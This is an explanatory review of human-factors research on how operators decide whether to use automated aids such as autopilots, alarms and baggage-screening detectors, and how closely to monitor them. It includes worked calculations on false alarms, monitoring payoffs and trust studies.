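# Deciding to use an automated system and deciding to monitor it: two points of human error

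## People who supervise automated systems

Automation means giving a machine a task, or part of a task, that a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft at its altitude, and a control system keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines it as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly carried out the function.

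Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, repeated an older observation that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need human beings to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. The operator is the person who works with such a system and can accept, refuse or override what it does. Pilots, control-room technicians and doctors who read the output of a diagnosis program are all operators. The machine they work with is an automated aid, which does, or advises on, part of a task a person could do.

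### Aids that act, warn or advise

An autopilot steers until somebody stops it, so if the operator does nothing, its action stands. Some twin-engine propeller aircraft carry a similar device, called an autofeather. When it senses that an engine has lost power on takeoff, it turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to cut their drag. It is meant to keep a startled crew from shutting down the wrong engine. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA review of cockpit automation, describes a flight out of Los Angeles on which a hose broke in the sensing mechanism and the device feathered a healthy right engine. The crew then mistakenly shut down the left one, the only engine still driving the aircraft, and came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

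An alarm alerts the operator but does not act on the task, so nothing changes until the operator responds. Its silence matters as much as its sound, because operators tend to assume that all is well when a working alarm is silent.

A diagnosis program advises the operator by proposing an answer, and the operator decides what to do with it. Bainbridge borrowed a list from an earlier writer of what advice to a plant operator can concern: the underlying cause of a problem, the relative importance of several problems, the actions available, or the way to carry one out. She thought that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps for themselves, and that they get no practice at working them out.

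A single device can serve more than one of these roles. An inertial navigation system, which tracks an aircraft's position by measuring its motion, can inform the pilots or send data directly to the autopilot. The operator's situation is quite different in the two cases.

### Supervisory control

Once a machine does the task, the operator's job is to watch it and step in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general instructions and leaves the details to them. For example, a driver using cruise control sets a speed for the car to hold, then watches the road and brakes when necessary.

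*Automation*, a short statement by Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Monitoring and intervening belong in separate categories because a supervisor can notice a problem and still be slow to act on it. In one incident that Wiener and Curry took from a cockpit newsletter, an aircraft under automatic navigation turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed immediately, but the aircraft swung through more than 45 degrees before the pilot intervened.

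### Why most alarms for a rare event can be false

The reliability of an aid is the share of cases in which it is right. For an alarm, this single figure covers two kinds of mistake, misses (faults the alarm fails to report) and false alarms (warnings when there is no fault). The number of each that an operator sees depends on the quality of the alarm and on the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs.

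Suppose a plant checks a pressure vessel 100,000 times, and a dangerous fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks. An alarm sounds in 99 percent of the checks with a fault and in only 1 percent of those without one.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 (a miss) | 100 |
| No fault | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

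The alarm is right in 99,000 cases out of 100,000, so its reliability is 99 percent. But it sounds 1,098 times, and only 99 of those warnings are true. About ten alarms in every eleven are false. The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem. If $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of faults that set off the alarm and $f$ the share of fault-free checks that do, then

$$P(\text{fault given an alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.00099}{0.00099 + 0.00999} \approx 0.09.$$

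The second term of the denominator is the larger one because fault-free checks outnumber faults by 999 to 1. Even a small error rate among them therefore produces far more false warnings than true ones. If the same alarm monitored a vessel that was faulty one time in ten, about 92 percent of its warnings would be true. In the original plant, when the alarm stays silent, a fault is present only once in nearly 99,000 checks.

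A designer can trade false alarms for missed faults, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence the alarm needs before it sounds. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, but catches only 90 percent of the faults. The plant now gets 90 true warnings and about 100 false ones, which is far more bearable for the people who answer them, but it misses ten faults instead of one. No setting removes both problems as long as the fault is rare and the sensor is unchanged.

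In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. They put much of the blame on designers who choose the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering the base rate of the event being detected.

An alarm can be well worth having even if it gives many false warnings. US airliners have carried ground proximity warning systems, which sound when an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground, since Congress required them in 1974. Pilots often denounced them for false alarms, but Wiener and Curry credited them with a dramatic fall in the number of such crashes and judged them very favourably on balance.

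Two accidents in their review show how difficult the operator's position can be. As a Texas International DC-9 was lifting its nose on takeoff from Denver, at about 150 knots, the stall warning sounded and the control column began to shake. Airspeed and pitch looked normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, but they believed this one and aborted. The warning was false. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and was severely damaged, and some passengers were injured. In the other accident, a captain came in to land much too fast while the ground proximity warning sounded three times. Company procedures required the crew to act on such alerts, but they did not. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above its reference speed and overran it, seriously injuring one person.

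Neither crew knew in advance whether its alarm was real, so the outcomes don't show that the DC-9 crew should have ignored theirs or that the other crew should have obeyed theirs. Wiener and Curry thought the DC-9 pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real, because they had a split second to decide and might otherwise have had an unflyable aircraft.

### From cockpit reports to a research question

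By 1980 there had been several cases in aviation in which the crew were not watching at all. The best known is the loss of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. A landing-gear light failed to come on during the approach. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and the crew worked on the problem while the autopilot flew. The captain and first officer removed the light fitting to check the bulb, then struggled to reassemble it. Meanwhile the autopilot had disengaged, and neither of them noticed that the aircraft was descending in a slow spiral. An altitude chime sounded in the cockpit, and a radar operator in Miami saw the altitude falling and asked the crew an ambiguous question. The aircraft hit the ground on a clear night, though the crew had every instrument they needed in front of them.

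Wiener and Curry also cite less dramatic reports. On one flight, the device that levels an aircraft off at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, and the pilots descended well below that altitude without noticing. A flight training manager wrote of "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency" among good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled the enroute training time it gave them before they took command of an older type of aircraft.

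Reports like these show that skilled crews can fail to check a machine, but they cannot show how often this happens. Investigators write up the flights on which something went wrong, not the thousands on which a pilot checked the altimeter and all was well. Wiener and Curry also warned that their summaries condensed very complex chains of causes.

According to the same review, many crew members made a different choice. They had noticed their manual flying getting worse and regularly turned off the autopilot to keep in practice, even though it appeared to work perfectly well.

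Three years later, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of the problem. Her main subject was process control, such as running chemical plants. She argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, notably monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

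Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. It also requires a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and the plant is likely to be behaving unusually.

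Bainbridge's discussion of monitoring drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. She reported that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks down, and an operator whose equipment has run acceptably for a long time will not watch the alarm closely either. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

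Her deepest objection is that even an attentive operator may be unable to check an automated system properly. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more variables, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of those decisions can be trusted.

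Bainbridge draws on other people's studies to argue that it is "impossible" to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, which is a strong claim. That limit does not show how well a busy operator checks several instruments over a shift, which later experiments on complacency were designed to measure. Whatever the exact limit, operators of a machine that rarely fails have little reason to check it and get little practice at doing so.

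Checking a machine can also add more work than the machine removes. Bainbridge cited a 1980 report by Ephrath of a system that performed worse with computer assistance than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, which suggests that operators may refuse a machine for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

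### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley organized this scattered material under four terms. Use, a neutral term, is the "voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by human operators". Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and the standard example is an ignored alarm.

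Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of what the machine covers. Bainbridge's designer, who leaves the operator with the leftover tasks, is an example. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two cases that many readers now associate with misuse and disuse. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

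The ship's crew and the mill operators erred at different points. The mill operators chose not to use the machine, while the crew reasonably used a navigation system but failed to catch its error. Some researchers have treated the two cases as opposites, too much reliance and too little. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both errors to a single choice between relying on automation and working by manual or less advanced means. The word "misuse" covers both failing to catch a system's error, as the crew did, and switching on a system that should have stayed off. A 2005 master's thesis by Stephanie Drzakowski at Michigan State University treated these two errors as belonging to separate decisions.

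An operator decides whether to use an automated aid, which means switching it on, handing it a task or asking for its advice. Once the aid is in use, the operator decides whether, how often and how closely to monitor it.

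## The two decision points and what an error at each one costs

In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) began with the observation that organizations spend heavily on automated systems, yet researchers had found no consistent link between more technology and better performance. Like several earlier writers, she attributed this less to faulty machines than to how people work with them. She identified two points where the operator must make a decision, and argued that a wrong decision at either one can severely reduce the joint performance of the person and the machine.

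The order matters. For an operator who decides against the aid and does the task by hand, the question of monitoring never arises.

Her test case was airport security. A screener looks at an X-ray image of a suitcase and either searches the bag or clears it. A button switches on an automated weapons detector, which scans the image for five seconds and then shows either an alert or the word "SAFE". The screener still makes the final choice. The decision to use the detector is whether to press the button, and the decision to monitor it is whether to accept "SAFE" or study the image as well.

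Some operators decide only whether to monitor, because the choice to use the system is not theirs. Airline pilots do not choose whether their aircraft carries a ground proximity warning system, and many employers require staff to use a particular program. Operators who do have a choice usually face it repeatedly, and what they notice while monitoring can affect their next decision to use the system. For example, a screener who notices several mistakes by the detector may leave it off for the next bag.

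### Four errors

Each decision can go wrong in two ways. When deciding whether to use an aid, an operator can leave a good one switched off. Drzakowski's example is a doctor who does not consult a diagnosis program that is much more likely than the doctor to be right. An operator can also switch on an aid that does the job worse than the operator would alone.

She called the failure to use a helpful system the major error at this point. She defended this ranking only briefly, but her introduction cites research in which even fairly simple algorithms consistently beat human judgement in many kinds of decision. If most aids are better than their operators, most wrong decisions about use will be failures to use them. In a workplace full of bad aids, the ranking would be reversed. The ranking fits poorly even with her own experiment, in which people who used the detector more tended to score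 lower, and scores fell more steeply with the less accurate of its two versions.

Once the aid is running, the operator can check it too little. Drzakowski cited a fatal airliner crash that the pilots could have prevented by overriding the autopilot four seconds sooner. Checking too much is harder to recognize, because nothing visibly goes wrong. The operator spends more time and attention on the checks than they are worth, and at the extreme redoes the whole task by hand. Bainbridge's example of operators who did worse with computer assistance than without it is a case of this error.

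We can't say how much checking is excessive without measuring the downside of the attention it takes. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so we can work out which division has the lowest penalty.

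Parasuraman and Riley's terms do not separate these four errors. Misuse can occur at either decision, and so can disuse, since an operator who ignores an alarm is disusing a system that is already on. Neither term covers checking a system too much.

### Reasons for keeping the decisions apart

The operator makes the two decisions at different times and with different information. Before pressing the button, a screener knows only the detector's general record. Afterwards, the screener also knows the detector's result for that suitcase and can compare it with the image.

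Getting one decision right does not make up for a mistake in the other. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had good reason to use an automated navigation system, but that did not protect them when it failed. Likewise, skill at catching a machine's errors does not help an operator who leaves a good machine switched off.

The remedies may differ too, and can even conflict. Publicizing a good detector's accuracy might encourage reluctant screeners to use it, but it could also persuade screeners who already use it that they needn't look at the image any more. Parasuraman and Riley gave partly different lists of influences on the two decisions. Both lists include mental workload. The list for use also includes trust and risk, while the list for monitoring includes the automation's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously its indicators show what state it is in. A more conspicuous indicator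 could help a pilot notice that the autopilot has disengaged, but it would hardly matter to a pilot who never engages it.

One objection is that a single repeated decision would explain both kinds of error. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* takes this view and gives three ways of getting the decision wrong. Operators may not recognize that both options are available, may misjudge how good each one is, or may knowingly pick the worse one. All three also apply to checking. A screener can forget that checking is possible, underestimate what it would catch, or skip it despite knowing it is worthwhile. On this view, the decision to monitor is a smaller version of the decision to use the system, in which the screener chooses whether to rely on the machine for one bag or check that bag by hand.

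But checking an aid is different from working by hand. A screener who checks has both the detector's result and their own judgment of the bag, and combining the two well can be more accurate than using either alone. Checking is therefore a third option, with its own value, besides relying on the machine or working manually. Only experiments can show whether the same attitudes drive the decision to use an aid and the decision to monitor it in practice.

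### What an aid is worth without monitoring

Drzakowski's scoring system can be used to quantify the four errors. The calculation below, which is not hers, combines her payoffs with invented figures for a screener's performance.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a general rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule assigns the task to whichever has the higher expected value, calculated from each one's probabilities of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm, the losses from wrong answers and gains from right ones, and the probability that a failure occurs.

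In Drzakowski's task, finding a gun or knife earned 100 points and missing one cost 100. Clearing a safe bag earned 25, and searching one cost 25. Thirty percent of the bags held a weapon. Suppose that whoever makes the decision is right with the same probability $p$ on armed bags and safe ones. The expected score per bag is then

$$V(p) = 0.3\,[100p - 100(1-p)] + 0.7\,[25p - 25(1-p)] = 47.5\,(2p-1).$$

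Perfect screening would score 47.5 points a bag and tossing a coin would score nothing. Searching every bag without looking would score 12.5.

A screener who is right 75 percent of the time when working alone averages 23.75 points a bag. Drzakowski used two versions of the detector, one right 85 percent of the time and the other 65 percent. A screener who accepts every answer averages 33.25 points with the better version and 14.25 with the poorer one, which is barely more than the average for searching everything.

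This screener loses 9.5 points a bag by leaving the good aid off and the same amount by trusting the poor one. The losses are equal only because the good aid is ten percentage points more accurate than the screener and the poor aid is ten less. A screener who was right 83 percent of the time would lose about 2 points a bag by refusing the good aid and about 17 by trusting the poor one, so which error matters more depends on the operator's accuracy as well as the aid's.

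### What monitoring adds

Let $a$ be the aid's accuracy. Suppose the operator checks its answers, corrects a share $d$ of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share $f$ of the right ones. The accuracy of the two together is

$$q = a(1-f) + (1-a)d.$$

Monitoring improves on the aid alone when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, when $(1-a)d > af$, or

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

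An aid that is right 85 percent of the time gives 5.67 right answers for every wrong one, so checking it helps only if the operator is more than 5.67 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Below that threshold, checking does harm. For the 65 percent aid the threshold is only 1.86. A better aid is harder to improve on because the operator has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake.

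Suppose the screener corrects 60 percent of the aid's errors and overturns 5 percent of its right answers, a ratio of 12. In 100 bags the good aid makes 15 errors, of which the screener fixes 9, while spoiling about 4 of the 85 right answers. Joint accuracy rises to 89.75 percent. With the poor aid the screener fixes 21 errors out of 35 and spoils about 3 right answers, and accuracy goes from 65 to 82.75 percent. In points per bag:

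| How the screener works | Aid right 85% of the time | Aid right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 23.75 | 23.75 |
| Accepts every answer | 33.25 | 14.25 |
| Checks carefully ($d=0.6$, $f=0.05$) | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| Always follows own judgement ($d=0.75$, $f=0.25$) | 23.75 | 23.75 |

A screener should switch on an aid that is less accurate than they are if they will check its output carefully, but not if they will accept it unchecked. Operators decide whether to use an aid before they start monitoring it, but the right decision depends on how they will monitor it.

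This also makes blame hard to assign. If a screener is scoring 14.25 points with the poor aid, the low score does not show which decision was the mistake, because switching the aid off would gain 9.5 points a bag and checking it carefully would gain 16.9.

The bottom row of the table describes a screener who switches the aid on, studies every image, and overrules the aid whenever the two disagree. If the screener is right 75 percent of the time whatever the aid's answer, this corrects three-quarters of the aid's errors and spoils a quarter of its right answers. The final accuracy is therefore the screener's own 75 percent, whichever aid is running. A log would record that this screener used the aid on every bag and caught more of its mistakes than the careful checker did. Yet with the good aid, this screener does no better than somebody who never switched it on. The careful checker scores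 higher by overruling the aid selectively, letting some of its errors through to keep most of its right answers.

The assumed rates for the careful checker are perhaps generous. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment for comparison. Students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, each for about three-quarters of a second. Roughly half the slides showed a soldier in varying degrees of camouflage. Before the students judged whether a soldier was present, a computer routine displayed its own verdict. They knew the routine was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. Students answered wrongly with probability 0.27 when the routine was wrong and 0.13 when it was right.

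In this report's terms, that makes $d$ about 0.73 and $f$ about 0.13. The match is approximate because Dzindolet and colleagues based their error rates on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. The ratio of the two rates is 5.6, which puts the break-even point at an aid accuracy of almost exactly 85 percent. A screener with these rates would raise the poor detector from 14.25 points a bag to about 30.5 but would add nothing to the good one. With an aid that was right 90 percent of the time, the same screener would lower joint accuracy to about 86 percent.

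Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that their participants were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it. This is correct as a comparison of probabilities, but it does not show which mistake happened more often. If the same two rates held for every group, 1,000 slides with the 90 percent aid would produce 27 wrong answers from following bad advice and 117 from rejecting good advice. With the 60 percent aid, there would be 108 and 78. To reduce total errors, people using the 90 percent aid would have to overrule it less, and those using the 60 percent aid would have to overrule it more.

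### The cost of time

In the table, checking adds 4.5 points a bag with the good aid and 16.9 with the poor one, not counting the time or attention it takes. If each check takes time or attention worth, say, 6 points, the screener should check the poor aid but not the good one. Checking the good aid would then be monitoring too much, even though it catches real errors.

Drzakowski's scoring system deducted 10 points a minute, so a five-second scan cost less than one point. The larger cost comes from her 20-minute limit, because a slower screener gets through fewer bags. Suppose that studying an image takes seven seconds, and that clicking a button and reading the result takes three. A screener working alone then handles 120 bags in a session. One who accepts the aid's answers without looking needs only eight seconds a bag and handles 150. Somebody who waits for the scan to finish before studying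 the image handles 80. The totals, before the deduction for time, are these:

| How the screener works | Bags | Aid right 85% of the time | Aid right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 120 | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Accepts every answer | 150 | 4,988 | 2,138 |
| Checks carefully after the scan | 80 | 3,021 | 2,489 |
| Checks carefully during the scan | 120 | 4,532 | 3,734 |

When time counts, the best way to use the good aid is without checking it. The poor aid is worth using only if the screener can study the image while the scan runs. Drzakowski's participants could do this because the image stayed on the screen and, as she remarked, they had little else to do. A few seconds' difference in how the work is arranged is enough to change whether a screener should use an aid and whether they should check it.

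### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses a single accuracy for armed and safe bags, but aids with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in value. Suppose two detectors are both right 85 percent of the time. One finds 95 percent of the weapons and correctly clears about 81 percent of the safe bags. The other finds only 60 percent of the weapons but clears about 96 percent of the safe bags. Accepting every answer earns 37.75 points a bag with the first detector and 22 with the second, less than the screener earns alone. This is why Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule counts misses and false alarms separately.

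Bags also differ in difficulty. Suppose the screener's 75 percent is an average of 95 percent on the easy half of the bags and 55 percent on the hard half, while the poor aid is right 65 percent of the time on both. Using the aid only for hard bags, and accepting whatever it says, gives 80 percent accuracy and 28.5 points a bag. This beats working alone, even though the screener never checks the aid. Drzakowski's participants switched the detector on more often for difficult images, but they were also worse at catching its errors on those images. A fixed $d$ therefore probably overstates how much checking helps on hard bags.

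The measure $d$ also doesn't distinguish between noticing an error and acting on it. A screener who spots a knife but defers to the detector lets through the same error as one who never looked. The rates may also change with the quality of the aid, since people may look less carefully when they have a good detector than when they have a bad one.

The simulation's biggest simplification concerns how rare weapons are and how much they matter. Drzakowski acknowledged that in real life letting a weapon through is far worse than searching bags unnecessarily. Weapons are also far rarer at an airport than in her simulation. If her point values stayed the same but only one bag per 1,000 held a weapon, clearing every bag without inspecting it would earn about 24.9 points a bag, against 17.6 for following the 85 percent detector. Finding or missing a weapon would have to count for about 4,400 points,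 rather than 100, before following that detector did better than clearing every bag.

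## How operators decide whether to use an aid

To decide well whether to press the detector's button, Drzakowski's screener has to realize that there is a choice, estimate how well the job would go with and without the detector, and then pick the better option. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce named an error for each step: a recognition error if the operator overlooks an option, an appraisal error if they misjudge one, and an action error if they knowingly pick the worse one.

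These errors can look the same to an observer. A screener who leaves a good detector off may have forgotten about it, underrate its accuracy, or prefer to do the job by hand. Publishing the detector's accuracy might persuade a screener who underrates it, but it would have little effect on one who enjoys searching the images.

### Noticing that there is a choice

Operators may use or ignore an aid out of habit, without noticing that they have a choice. A driver may own a car with cruise control for years and never think of using it on an empty motorway, while another switches it on in heavy rain because they always use it on that road. Laboratory experiments give little idea of how common this error is, because the experimenter normally explains both options at the start, which prevents participants from overlooking the choice.

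Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, yet not have time to engage it. A log would record only that the aid was off. Operators may also have trouble recognizing when an aid would be useful if they cannot see how much it is helping or whether it has failed, according to earlier work cited in Patton's 2023 doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

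### The pasteurization plant

Much of what researchers know about the next step, comparing the aid with oneself, comes from two studies of a simulated orange juice factory that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran a pasteurization plant, which heats juice to make it safe, for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems manually or automatically, and could easily switch between the two. One subsystem failed periodically in either mode. At the end of each session, participants rated how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were that they could do the job manually.

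Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the thesis behind this work, found that a fault lowered trust over several trials, with the biggest drop at once and smaller effects afterward. Trust also recovered slowly once a temporary fault was over. It was fairly specific to each controller, so a fault in one did not make people distrust others that worked independently of it.

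Participants tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it was greater than their confidence in themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was greater. Researchers often express this comparison as trust minus self-confidence. It makes sense as a rule of thumb because an aid is more useful to an operator who does badly without it. Patton reports that Moray and two colleagues later found that changing a system's reliability changed people's trust in it but not their self-confidence.

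Lee's thesis tested the idea with a time-series model, which uses what happened on earlier trials to help predict the next one. In simplified form,

$$U_t = \phi\,U_{t-1} + \beta\,(T_t - S_t) + c,$$

where $U_t$ is the share of trial $t$ that the operator spends in automatic control, $T_t$ is trust and $S_t$ is self-confidence. The constant $c$ is the operator's personal leaning toward automatic or manual control, and $\phi$ measures inertia, the tendency to carry on as before. The full model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three controllers.

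An invented example shows how an operator can break the rule in such a model. Let $\phi = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$. An operator whose trust is two points above their self-confidence settles at $U = 1$, which is fully automatic control. A fault then lowers trust to two points below self-confidence, where it stays. Under the rule, the operator should switch to manual control, but their use of the automation falls only to 80 percent on the next trial, then to 64, 51 and 41 percent. With a stronger leaning toward automation, $c = 0.3$, the operator would stay at 100 percent despite the fault.

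Real participants behaved somewhat like this. Dzindolet and colleagues stress that people in the plant experiments rarely changed their allocations during a session, even after failures, and that some tended to favor manual control and others automation. If people mostly keep the same setting, their last setting predicts their next one well whatever they think of the machine, so we shouldn't read the 60.9 to 86.5 percent as the predictive power of trust minus self-confidence.

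Curiosity produces other exceptions. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the system behaves. This could lead someone to try a controller they distrust or take over from one they trust. In a more recent study by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), cited by Patton, people who trusted the automation less than they trusted themselves still did not work exclusively by hand.

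### Misjudging the aid and oneself

An operator who follows the rule will still choose badly if either estimate is wrong. People often expect too much of an aid before they have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues told some students that an automatic detector would help them with 200 slides, and told others that the previous participant would help them. They warned both groups that the helper was imperfect. On average, students expected the machine to make about 14 errors and the person to make about 46.

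High expectations may lead people to underrate an automated aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids after using them, perhaps because errors stand out when people expect perfection. In one of these studies, a simulated warehouse task, experimenters told participants that their aid was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, although it was 75 percent reliable for everyone. Participants who were told 60 or 75 percent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 percent were more accurate. This complicates the explanation based on expectations, since the group with the highest expectations did not give the lowest ratings.

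People can misjudge their own ability just as badly. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation was modelled on the participants' behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves. Patton cites two studies in which manual skill had little relation to the use of automation. Riley found no correlation between people's accuracy on their own and how often they used automation. De Vries and colleagues found that people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely than good planners to use the route-planning aid.

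Familiarity with the task can have a similar effect. When a car navigation aid made mistakes, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. This may be sensible, because a driver who knows the streets has a better alternative.

### Is 70 percent reliability the cutoff?

One well-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth using comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 pooled earlier experiments on aids that diagnose a problem or warn of one. They plotted each aid's reliability against how much better or worse people did with it than without it. The trend crossed zero at around 70 percent. Below that, on average, people would have been better off with no aid. Zhang and colleagues put the critical range at 70 to 75 percent.

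The threshold near 70 percent is an average over particular tasks and people, so it can't be a general rule for aids. As in the baggage-screening calculation, the accuracy an aid needs depends on how well the operator performs without it and how well they check its answers. The threshold could therefore reflect how hard the pooled tasks were for the people who did them.

Lee and See concluded that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse. They report some evidence that trust falls off rapidly once reliability drops below a certain level, but that level was 90, 70 or 60 percent depending on the study. Predictability seems to matter as much as the number of errors. In plant simulations, a small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large, constant one. People will also rely on an aid with a known fault if they have learned to work around it.

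People do not reliably base their use of an aid on whether it would help them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability drops below about 75 percent, when they would do better to ignore it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the observation that people tend to disregard any aid that is not perfectly accurate, even when its advice might help.

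A useless aid can slow people down even when they are free to ignore it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 36 students in Taiwan judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. In some sessions, a cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82 percent of the time and another 50 percent, no better than chance. Students answered more slowly with the 50 percent aid than with no aid, presumably because a suggestion takes time to read and dismiss. The 82 percent aid did not make them significantly faster than working alone, although correct suggestions did help on the harder shapes.

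The researchers excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time on hard shapes when the good aid misled them, because they thought these students weren't engaging with the task. But someone who had decided to trust an aid that was right 82 percent of the time would probably make the same errors on hard shapes. We therefore learn more from the experiment about people who kept making up their own minds than about people who delegated.

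In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed aids of different reliability at random within a session. Each aid's overall reliability now affected performance less, and the correctness of its suggestion on a given trial affected it more, probably because operators had trouble keeping track of how reliable each aid was.

### Workload, effort and risk

People tend to follow an aid's advice more on difficult tasks when the aid is always present. The evidence is less clear on whether difficulty also makes them more likely to switch an aid on, as common sense suggests, and Patton ran three experiments to find out why.

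In the first study, 150 undergraduates did two jobs at once in a simulated warehouse. On one side of the screen, packages filled a truck, which participants had to dispatch within three seconds of it becoming full. On the other side, they matched package codes, which were either easy to tell apart or made up of similar letters such as O, Q and C. An optional alert announced when a truck was ready, but it was wrong about two trucks in every fifteen. Everybody tried the task with and without the alert before choosing whether to use it.

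When the codes were harder, participants' accuracy on them fell from 93 to 81 percent, and the share of trucks dispatched correctly fell from 63 to 57 percent. Yet between 55 and 60 percent of participants turned the alert on at either level of difficulty, with no significant difference between the two. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand fell only from 6.55 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale. If they did not notice that they were doing worse, they had no new reason to turn the alert on.

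In Patton's second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. The third experiment changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was, and perceived workload influenced use of the aid. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar finding by Schwark and colleagues, in which people searching images used an aid more when the experimenters labelled the task as difficult, whatever its actual difficulty. Operators seem to respond to the difficulty they perceive, so they may not turn to the aid when a task gets harder without their noticing.

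In the warehouse study too, participants who never switched the alert on trusted it less than those who used it once or twice. But Patton asked about trust after each choice, to avoid prompting participants to think about it beforehand. The ratings may therefore partly reflect the choices themselves, since those who refused the alert had less experience of it and a decision to justify.

Using an aid also takes work. If it takes a minute to set up and saves ten seconds each time, it saves time overall only after six uses. Lee and See note that the effort of configuring and engaging automation can make it sensible to leave a capable, trusted aid off. An observer who compares only the accuracy of person and machine would wrongly call this disuse.

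Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that tired people would use automation more, because doing the job by hand takes them more effort. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but require the driver to supervise constantly. Some of them instead gave fatigue as a reason for switching the automation off, and one had left the city-street version off for a whole trip because of tiredness. The prediction depends on the aid reducing work. If the aid needs close watching, a tired person may find it easier to drive.

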